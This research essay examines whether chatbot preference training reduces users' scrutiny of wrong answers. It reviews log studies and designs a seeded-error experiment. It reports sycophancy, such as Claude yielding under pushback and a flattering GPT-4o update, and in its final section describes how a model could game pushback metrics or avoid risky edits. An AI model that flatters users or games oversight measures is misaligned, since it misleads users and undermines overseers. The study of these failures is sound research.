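Users can push back more on topics where a model is more sycophantic, probably because pushback makes the model more sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for advice about their own lives. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of the relationship conversations, compared with 9% across all the advice conversations.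 It was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't, and Anthropic believes that Claude gives way under pressure. The difference between topics therefore probably doesn't show that agreement increases pushback.

### How simulated users differ

Simulated users would make it easy to test many checkpoints on the same conversations. To test whether they behave like real users, Huang gave AI models each conversation up to the chatbot's answer and asked them to write the user's next message.

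| Who replied | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Luna 6 (OpenAI) | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Sol 6.1 (OpenAI) | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude models replied in only about 200 of the conversations. In those, real users pushed back about 21% of the time after the chatbot's challenges and about 9% after its endorsements. Sonnet and Opus reacted to the chatbot's stance at least as strongly as real users did, but they pushed back far more often overall. Haiku's overall rate was the closest to real users', though slightly lower. Its gap between challenges and endorsements was only about half as wide as theirs, but the sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance.

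Luna objected to the chatbot's errors regardless of whether the chatbot agreed with the user. When the chatbot did agree, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time if the judge rated the chatbot correct and 58.1% of the time otherwise. In one conversation, a user argued that, to an outside observer, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

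This could seriously distort a comparison of checkpoints. If the share of answers endorsing the user rose from 50% to 70%, Luna's pushback rate would stay at 27.1%, so the simulation would not show the fall that Huang's figures predict for real users. The simulation would also exaggerate the effect of better answers. Suppose all of a chatbot's answers endorse the user, and training cuts the share of wrong ones from 30% to 20%. Luna's pushback rate would drop from 28.8% to 24.6%, while real users' would drop from 8.7% to 8.2%.

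Showing Luna real users' replies to similar answers lowered its overall rate slightly but didn't make it react to whether the chatbot agreed. Huang then told it to do so, and to use only knowledge the user had shown. The gap between challenges and endorsements rose to 12 points, close to the 10 points for real users in the same conversations. Luna may just have followed the instruction about agreement, because it still disputed incorrect challenges about as often as before (52.0% versus 53.7%).

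### Wrong answers that nobody disputes

Few studies of real use check the quality of the answers. Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *WallM*, did so for WaLLM, a general-purpose chatbot they ran on WhatsApp for people in Pakistan, Sudan and African communities in the United States. They reviewed about 360 requests from its first three months and judged about 9% of the answers unacceptable, mostly because they were inaccurate or out of date. Users showed no sign of doubting nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable answers.

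Eltigani and colleagues counted rewording a question or asking for a new answer as doubt, so users probably checked or challenged well below a third of bad answers. Most of the errors they didn't dispute came well after their first sessions, so they were not just trying the chatbot out.

But 9% of 360 is only about 32 answers. With so few, the share that went undisputed could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. Also, a handful of people wrote most of the requests, so the result may reflect their habits more than those of users in general.

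Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, searched on a much larger scale for failures that users didn't dispute. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it labeled 63% as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The failures go well beyond factual errors and include answers that missed what the user wanted.

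Many of these users never replied. Nearly two-thirds of all conversations ended after a single answer. When Potts and Sudhof excluded these single-answer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign dropped from 79% to 50%.

They also gave 2,000 of the single-answer requests to four newer models. These models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. This second finding tells us little about users of newer models, because no user replied to the new answers.

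### Finished work and coding agents

People may also question an answer less when it looks like finished work. In its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of skilled use in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January. About 12% of them produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In those conversations, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question Claude's reasoning, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

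Shorter conversations and careless requests don't explain why users questioned artifacts less. Users who were making artifacts stated their goals more clearly and refined the results more often. Conversations with that kind of refinement were generally 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning, so one would expect users to question artifacts more.

Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking, but gives two other explanations. Accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout. Users may also test the work outside the conversation, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. If raters favour a polished look, preference training could make users even less likely to check. But Anthropic compared different tasks, not models with different training.

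Coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves, get far more pushback than chatbots. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. Pushback here means corrections, rejections and reports of failure, so the rate isn't directly comparable with the 28.7% for chat. Faults are also easier to notice in code that crashes than in an answer that gives a wrong deadline.

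The pushback rate was about the same whether the agent wrote all the code or only some of it. Yet code the agent wrote almost alone introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for code people and agents wrote together. The two kinds of session probably involved different projects, so this doesn't prove that users checked less carefully. Still, it shows that a steady pushback rate doesn't guarantee that users catch the same share of errors, especially errors that don't stop a program from running.

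Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A researcher who measured only one of these behaviors could conclude that experience either reduces or increases oversight, depending on which one they chose.

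Interruptions are an imperfect measure of pushback. Users supplied corrections or missing technical context in only 32% of them, and another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident or skilled from the start.

How often users push back also depends on what an agent asks them to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users rejected 3% of requests to carry out individual actions but 39% of Claude's proposed plans. Most of the individual actions were probably safe, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, users of the same product can look compliant or demanding depending on which decisions researchers count.

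Anthropic also reported a test in which the request on screen changed to a clearly dangerous command during a coding task. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This resembles the complacency that psychologists found in flight simulator studies. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check.

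### Why logs can't isolate the effect of training

Suppose users of a chatbot pushed back less in April than they had the previous October, and the developer released a new model in between. The new model's training may have caused the drop, but several other changes over the same months could have caused it too.

People's tasks can change quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. If users pushed back on 50% of turns when fixing code and 30% otherwise, the drop in code fixing alone would lower the overall pushback rate from 36.6% to 33.8%.

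Researchers can correct for changes in the mix of tasks by calculating the pushback rate for each kind of task and applying the same mix to both dates. However, the tasks within each category may have changed too. Over the same period, the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%, and it rose within most kinds of work. People were probably giving Claude harder jobs, which could increase pushback and hide a fall caused by training.

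The users change as well. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so later logs contain many more beginners. Since beginners and experienced users supervise the agent differently, the average across all users could change even if no individual behaved differently. The product can also change. From August 2026, many new Claude Code sessions stopped asking users to approve each action, so those users had fewer requests to reject.

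Users might also push back less because a better model makes fewer mistakes. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have had fewer mistakes to correct, become less watchful, or both.

Public chat logs have all of these problems. WildChat's conversations run from 2023 to 2025, a period when its models, its users and the public's knowledge of chatbots all changed. All of its models also had preference training, so the logs include no conversations with an otherwise identical model that lacked it.

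### Which comparisons would come closest

Logs would be more informative if researchers followed the same people through a change of model. They could compare each person's pushback on similar tasks in the weeks before and after the change, and use people whose model stayed the same as a control group. Suppose pushback on wrong answers falls from 40% to 34% among people who switch, and from 40% to 38% among those who don't. The estimated effect of the new model is then a drop of four percentage points, because the other two would probably have occurred anyway.

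Comparing pushback between model versions works best if the developer changes the model for everyone in a group at once. If people choose when to switch, those who trust the new model may switch first. Researchers would also need to fact-check a sample of answers from each version and compare pushback on wrong answers that take the same stance and are equally easy to check.

The timing of a drop in pushback also helps identify its cause. A sudden drop on the day of a release suggests that the new model caused it, while a gradual decline suggests that users gained experience or brought different tasks. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it found that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew smoothly across several releases, which suggested that better models weren't the only cause. But training could still cause a gradual decline, because people may take weeks to learn to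 trust a more confident chatbot.

A release that the developer later withdraws is even more useful, such as OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. If the update made users less critical, their pushback on comparable wrong answers should have fallen after the release and risen again after the withdrawal. A steady trend in users or tasks would not produce both changes. However, the update lasted only a few days, and people soon learned that it was flattering, which may have changed how they treated it. ShareChat covers that period, but people may have chosen to share the most flattering answers.

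Training aimed at one subject creates a similar opportunity. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on invented conversations meant to make it less sycophantic about relationships. In a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, it was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new data contributed, because many things change between models. It also didn't report how users reacted. If Huang's results apply, users should push back more on a less agreeable Claude, particularly about relationships. But Opus 4.7 also became less sycophantic on other subjects, so conversations about them wouldn't be a clean control group.

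Developers' own A/B tests are the strongest comparison available from real use. Because assignment is random and both versions run during the same period, users, tasks and dates should match on average. A developer could fact-check a sample of answers from both groups and count how often users disputed the wrong ones. The result would still combine the effects of everything that differed between the versions, so attributing it to preference training would require testing two versions that differ only in that stage.

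## Designing a test that isolates the effect

Researchers could answer most of the question by comparing two versions of a chatbot that differ only in preference training, but only if they choose the right measure.

### Why the raw pushback rate fails

The raw pushback rate, the share of all answers that users check or challenge, can mislead, as three hypothetical models show. Model A is right 80% of the time, and its users push back on 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Model B has the same users, behaving the same way, but is right 90% of the time. Model C is as accurate as A, but its users push back on only 15% of its wrong answers.

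| Model | Right answers | Pushback on wrong answers | Pushback on right answers | Raw pushback rate | Unquestioned errors, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 5% | 7.5% | 7% |
| C | 80% | 15% | 5% | 7% | 17% |

Replacing A with B is an improvement, while replacing A with C suppresses scrutiny. Yet the raw rates for B and C are only half a point apart, even though in 1,000 answers B's users would let 70 errors pass and C's would let 170. Jackson and colleagues reported a fall in dissatisfied follow-ups for Cursor's coding model, but they measured it as a raw rate, so we can't tell from it alone which of the two changes occurred.

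The error-conditional pushback rate, the share of wrong answers that users check or challenge, does separate B from C, because it stays at 30% for B and drops to 15% for C. But it doesn't show whether users are worse off overall. If a fourth model is right 95% of the time and its users push back on 15% of its errors, only about 4% of its answers are unquestioned errors. That is far fewer than with A, even though users question only half as large a share of errors as they do with A. A study should therefore report both the error-conditional pushback rate and the share of all answers that are unquestioned errors, because training can make users question errors less often and still leave them with fewer mistakes.

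### Separating poorer discernment from greater reluctance

Users of model C might object to fewer errors because they can no longer tell wrong answers from right ones, or because they need to feel surer before they object. Researchers can distinguish these explanations using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal, such as a tumour on a scan, from things that look like it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who oversee AI systems. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) apply it to a commercial test they are developing to measure how well people work with AI.

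For pushback, the signal is a wrong answer. A hit is pushback on a wrong answer, and a false alarm is pushback on a right one. The theory assumes that every answer leaves the user with some amount of doubt, that wrong answers cause more doubt on average, and that the user objects when the doubt passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe the user:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

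The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the user tells wrong answers from right ones, and is zero for a user who objects to both equally often. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the user is to object. The table compares models A and C with two cases in which only one of these numbers changes.

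| Case | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Model C | 15% | 5% | 0.61 | 1.34 |
| Same discernment as A, more reluctance | 15% | 1.6% | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| Poorer discernment than A, same reluctance | 22% | 8.2% | 0.61 | 1.08 |

C's users object to right answers as often as A's users do. If they had only become more reluctant to object, they would have objected to fewer right answers too. Most of the change is therefore in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and d′, which measures that ability, is almost halved.

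The rise in c for model C does not show that users have also become more reluctant to object. The amount of doubt that makes them object is the same distance above a typical right answer as before. The value of c rose because it is measured from the midpoint between typical right and typical wrong answers, which moves when wrong answers become harder to recognise. Researchers should therefore check the false-alarm rate before interpreting a change in c.

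The theory also assumes that people examine every answer, which chatbot users don't. Suppose A's users start examining half as many answers but are just as good at judging the ones they examine. Both rates halve, to 15% and 2.5%. The formulas then give a d′ of 0.92 and a c of 1.50, so part of the drop in attention looks like a loss of discernment. To distinguish the two, researchers need a record of which answers users examined.

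Individual users also see too few errors for the formulas to work well. Someone who sees four wrong answers and disputes none has a hit rate of zero, for which z is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which turns 0/4 into 0.5/5, or 10%. They also advise estimating sensitivity across several tasks. An experiment on preference training can pool all the users of each checkpoint, since it doesn't need a score for each person.

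### Why both groups need the same error rate

People would probably treat B, the more accurate model, differently from A, although the example assumed they wouldn't. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets such as weapons in luggage. Each compared a condition where about half the images contained a target with one where fewer did, usually 2–5%. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a standardised effect of −1.80 on the criterion), but their sensitivity hardly changed (0.13, which could be chance). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be inflated, but the direction was consistent.

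Some of this reluctance is sensible. Under Peh and colleagues' formula, if the harms and benefits stay the same, the strength of evidence a person should require before objecting is proportional to the odds that an answer is right. Those odds are 4 to 1 for A and 9 to 1 for B, so B's users should require evidence 2.25 times as strong. If they adjusted fully and kept a d′ of 1.12, they would push back on about 11% of B's errors instead of 30%. Even then, unquestioned errors would make up only about 9% of B's answers, compared with 14% of A's.

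A study that compared how users treat each checkpoint's own errors could therefore find that users push back on errors much less often, even if the new wording had no effect. The shift may be smaller in conversation, since the people in these search experiments made quick judgements about images. Researchers can avoid the problem by making sure that users of both checkpoints encounter errors equally often.

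Researchers should also wait until the end to tell participants which answers were wrong. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right.

### Choosing the checkpoints and groups

The earlier checkpoint should be the last one saved before preference training, but many developers don't publish it. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, compared Meta's raw text predictors with its finished chatbots and notes that Meta doesn't release the checkpoints in between. The developers of Tülu 3, the open recipe described at the start, publish checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, so those models are a practical choice.

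Hackenburg and colleagues have already tested how people react to differently trained versions of one model. They compared Llama models with no persuasion training, with fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, with a reward model that picked the most persuasive reply, and with both methods. The same approach would work for studying pushback.

Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of three groups, without telling them which:

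| Group | Who writes the answers |
|---|---|
| Before | The checkpoint from before preference training |
| Restyled | The earlier checkpoint writes a draft, and the later one rewords it without changing its claims |
| After | The checkpoint from after preference training |

Comparing the before and after groups gives the total effect on users who encounter the same errors. Comparing the before and restyled groups shows how much of that effect comes from wording, because the claims are the same. Someone has to check that the claims match, since a model asked only to change its tone may also add or drop claims, as happened when Hosking and colleagues asked chatbots to sound assertive. The restyled group also can't show the effect of extra detail, because adding detail usually adds claims.

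Everything else should match, including the interface, the hidden instructions and the time people wait for an answer. Rewording takes longer, so the other two groups need a short delay.

### Giving people real tasks with known errors

Participants need a reason to care about the answers. Researchers could recruit people from small charities and ask them to use the chatbot to find grants they might apply for, with the real grant notices open in another tab. The researchers would already know what is in each notice, so they could tell which answers were wrong. They should give participants the usual warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, but not ask them to look for any.

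Researchers would insert a few errors into each conversation so that they know which answers deserve pushback. A program should do this after the chatbot writes its answer, for instance by changing "Friday" to "Monday", because asking the chatbot to make the mistake may not work. When Peh and colleagues told a current commercial model to state a falsehood about a participant's materials, it refused all five times, and its explanation sometimes revealed the planned error.

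The program also has to check whether later answers correct the seeded error. In another test by Peh and colleagues, the model corrected every error in a draft when it had the source. A chatbot that can read the notice might therefore correct "Monday" before the user has reacted. The researchers should exclude any seeded error where this happens and report how often it happens in each group.

All three groups should get the same false claims, with the same evidence available to contradict them. To judge how hard an error is to find, researchers can show a separate set of people the bare claim, such as "Applications close on Monday", and see how many find the contradiction in the notice. They should not adjust the errors so that people find them equally often in each chatbot's wording. If the later checkpoint's wording makes errors harder to find, this adjustment would remove that part of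 the effect.

Some of the correct answers in the test should be surprising, such as a deadline that falls on a public holiday. Peh and colleagues recommend including true but surprising statements alongside errors, because people who suspect everything would score well on a test that counts only the errors they catch.

Seeding errors can itself make people more careful. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in only 10% of displays. They found it more often when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. A later experiment suggested that the students improved because the letter seemed more common, rather than because of the feedback. Seeded errors should therefore be about as common as real ones. Even then, participants may catch more errors than they would at home, so the difference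 between groups is more informative than any one group's rate.

Seeded errors can also make a useful change in tone look harmful. If training has taught a chatbot to sound sure only when it is right, changing the date in one of its sure answers gives the user a mistake in a tone the chatbot would normally reserve for correct answers. Researchers should therefore also fact-check the chatbots' unedited answers and separately report how often users push back on the mistakes in them. That comparison is less controlled, because the two checkpoints make different mistakes, but it preserves whatever connection there is between tone and accuracy.

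### Following up on silence

People who like a chatbot may stay longer and see more errors. The main analysis could therefore use only the first seeded error in each conversation, placed at the same point for everyone, and include it even if the participant doesn't reply.

Researchers can also learn about doubts that participants don't voice. The finished list of grants shows whether the participant wrote down Monday or Friday. With consent, a browser log shows whether they opened the notice and when. In a questionnaire at the end, researchers can ask whether any answers seemed doubtful and what the participant did about them. Asking earlier would prompt people to check the remaining answers.

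The researchers should contact anyone who leaves partway through to ask whether they lost confidence in the chatbot or just ran out of time, although people may misremember why they left.

Contacting people who leave also matters ethically, because they may still believe a false deadline. Before participants go, the researchers should give them a list of each seeded error beside the correct fact, and send the same list to anyone who left early. *Debriefing works*, a study that exposed people to fabricated news stories, reports that its debriefing successfully retracted the misinformation. Errors about medicines or legal rights would still be a bad choice, since no debriefing reaches everyone.

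### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose users push back on 30% of wrong answers before preference training, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%. With the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250 wrong answers

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula treats every wrong answer as independent, but pushback is clustered by conversation. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation that lies between conversations. If it is 0.2 and each conversation has five wrong answers, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8.

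| Wrong answers per person | Wrong answers needed per group | People needed per group | Answers each person reads if 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 750 | 10 |
| 5 | 2,250 | 450 | 25 |

Showing each person more errors reduces the number of people needed but makes the sessions longer. Two errors in ten answers looks like a reasonable compromise and requires 2,250 people across the three groups. If the main analysis uses only the first error each person sees, the test requires the larger number of people in the top row.

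The value of 0.2 is close to the figure Biswas and Lin found in real conversations, which falls to 0.184 after adjusting for topic, model and other differences. Their figures cover replies to all checkable answers, right or wrong, and people given similar tasks may vary less. A pilot study could give a better estimate before the researchers recruit everyone.

Detecting a smaller effect would require far more data. A fall from 30% to 28% takes about 8,000 wrong answers per group to detect, even without clustering. Changes in false alarms are also hard to detect. If each person sees ten answers, eight of them right, a group of 750 sees 6,000 right answers. With the same correlation within conversations, these are equivalent to about 2,500 independent answers, enough to detect a fall from 5% to about 3.4%.

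The researchers should also prepare perhaps a hundred errors of different kinds and show each participant a random selection. If everyone saw the same two errors, the study could establish only how training affects reactions to those two, even with thousands of participants.

### Which results would count for or against the hypothesis

Researchers should say in advance which results would count as evidence of suppressed scrutiny. The table lists the main possible results for seeded errors, comparing the after group with the before group.

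| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Less pushback on errors, as much or more on right answers, and more errors in the finished work | Users have become worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. This is the strongest support for the hypothesis. |
| Less pushback on both, and more errors in the finished work | Users have become more reluctant to object or are examining fewer answers. This also supports the hypothesis. |
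| Less pushback on errors, but no more errors in the finished work | Users are checking elsewhere or correcting mistakes silently. Pushback has fallen, but scrutiny has not. |
| Less pushback on seeded errors, but not on the chatbot's own | The later checkpoint's tone may be a useful guide to its accuracy, so users have some reason to trust it. |
| Almost no difference, with a narrow margin of error | This is evidence against an effect large enough to matter, at least for these models and tasks. |

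If pushback falls, the restyled group helps separate the effect of wording from the effect of content. Suppose users push back on 30% of errors in the before group, 26% in the restyled group and 25% in the after group. Wording would then account for about four points of the five-point fall, and differences in the answers' content for the rest. With 1,500 wrong answers in each group, though, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

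A study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. With 300 independent wrong answers per group, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the study could easily miss a five-point fall in pushback. The researchers might decide beforehand that a fall of less than three points is too small to matter, and count the result against the hypothesis only if the margin of error rules out a fall of three points or more.

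Even a clear result would apply to only one model and one set of preference data. Repeating the experiment with a second model trained on different preference data would show whether the effect holds for preference training in general.

### Cheaper tests

The easiest test would be to look for pushback in the 8,473 conversations that Kirk and colleagues released from PRISM-X. Nobody appears to have published this analysis, but anyone starting it should first ask the team whether it is already under way.

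PRISM-X has about 4,000 user replies for each model. If a fifth of the answers that users replied to made a checkable claim, and a fifth of those claims were wrong, each model would have only about 160 wrong answers. That is enough to detect a fall in the pushback rate from 30% to about 17%, but not a fall to 25%. Even a clear difference would show only the effect of a second round of preference training.

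The side-by-side display is another problem, because someone who sees Friday in three panels and Monday in the fourth has a clue that an answer may be wrong, which an ordinary user lacks. Coders should also exclude the conversations with technical errors in the models' replies, about 6.7% of the total, because a complaint about a broken reply is not pushback on a claim. The transcripts would still be useful for testing a coding scheme before anyone pays for a new experiment.

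Developers have better data because they can randomly assign users to model versions. In a staged rollout, they give a new version to a small random share of users before everyone else. They can also keep a random holdout group on the old version for weeks or months after the release. Comparing this group with other users can reveal slow changes that a rollout lasting a few days would miss, such as users checking answers less as they come to trust a chatbot.

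Both methods depend on what the developer measures. The flattering GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's A/B test because people liked it. Measuring pushback on errors takes much more work, since someone has to fact-check the answers. For each version, finding 1,250 wrong answers means checking about 12,500 if 10% are wrong. AI models could do much of the checking, but if they overlook the same subtle mistakes as users, the sample will contain mostly obvious ones and users will seem better at noticing mistakes than they are.

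To isolate the effect of preference training, a developer would have to build a matching version without that stage, but might be unwilling to give customers a chatbot they are likely to enjoy less. A holdout group also goes without everything else new in the update, which is hard to justify if those improvements include safety fixes.

Simulated users cost the least, but Huang found that some of them react to different things than real people do, so researchers would first have to validate each simulated user against human replies. Simulated users may also be too competent. Peh and colleagues told an AI model to play job candidates who shared too much information or checked too much, but it still mostly acted carefully. Simulated users are more useful for finding faults in the experiment, such as a seeded error that the program fails to insert.

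### What a developer could monitor

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* already tracks related behaviour. It used a separate classifier for each of 11 behaviours, including checking facts and questioning Claude's reasoning. Each classifier marks a behaviour as present or absent in a whole conversation, so a user who questions one of five errors counts the same as a user who questions all five. The index also doesn't record which answers were wrong, so it can't be used to distinguish model B from model C.

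A developer could add that information by fact-checking a random sample of answers every month and publishing four figures for each version:

- the share of answers that are wrong
- the share of wrong answers that users check or challenge
- the share of right answers that users check or challenge
- unquestioned errors as a share of all answers

Researchers should break down the figures by task type and by how much harm an error could do, because a wrong deadline matters more than a wrong film date.

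Airport security offers a precedent for seeding errors into everyday work. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and screeners who spot it immediately learn that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

A chatbot developer shouldn't put false deadlines into customers' work without asking them, but could run a similar programme with volunteers, which might also teach them to check. In the letter-search experiments, however, practice helped mainly with targets like those people had practised on, so volunteers who learned to catch wrong dates might still miss invented sources.

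### How the figures could be gamed

Developers could improve some of these figures without helping users. The table shows two altered versions of model A. One makes obvious mistakes in another 10% of its answers, and users catch 90% of those. The other adds a warning to every answer, so users push back more on both right and wrong answers.

| Version | Wrong answers | Pushback on wrong answers | Pushback on right answers | Unquestioned errors, as a share of all answers | d′ |
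|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% | 1.12 |
| With extra glaring mistakes | 30% | 50% | 5% | 15% | 1.64 |
| With a warning on every answer | 20% | 45% | 25% | 11% | 0.55 |

If a chatbot starts making new, glaring mistakes, users will push back on a larger share of its errors, and their measured ability to tell wrong answers from right ones (d′) will rise, even though the chatbot is worse. A developer who reported only pushback on errors could present this as users scrutinizing answers more closely. The overall share of wrong answers would reveal the problem, and so would pushback on a fixed set of seeded errors, which wouldn't include the new mistakes.

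With warnings on every answer, users would catch 30 more errors per 1,000 answers but also raise 160 more needless objections. Those objections take time and may lead a chatbot to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Misinformation researchers face a similar problem. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* used signal detection theory because earlier studies had found that training people to resist false claims can make them more likely to call any statement false.

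A chatbot might also end each answer with "Shall I double-check that?", and a developer could count every "yes" as pushback. Coders should record these replies separately, because the user may have accepted the offer without doubting the answer.

These tricks can arise without anyone intending them. If a developer rewards a model for the share of its errors that users catch, training could lead it to make errors that are easy to catch. Because Cursor was also monitoring how often its coding model edited code, it discovered that the model was avoiding risky edits. Developers who monitor pushback should likewise keep it out of the training reward. They should also ask someone outside the training team to choose the seeded errors and keep them secret.
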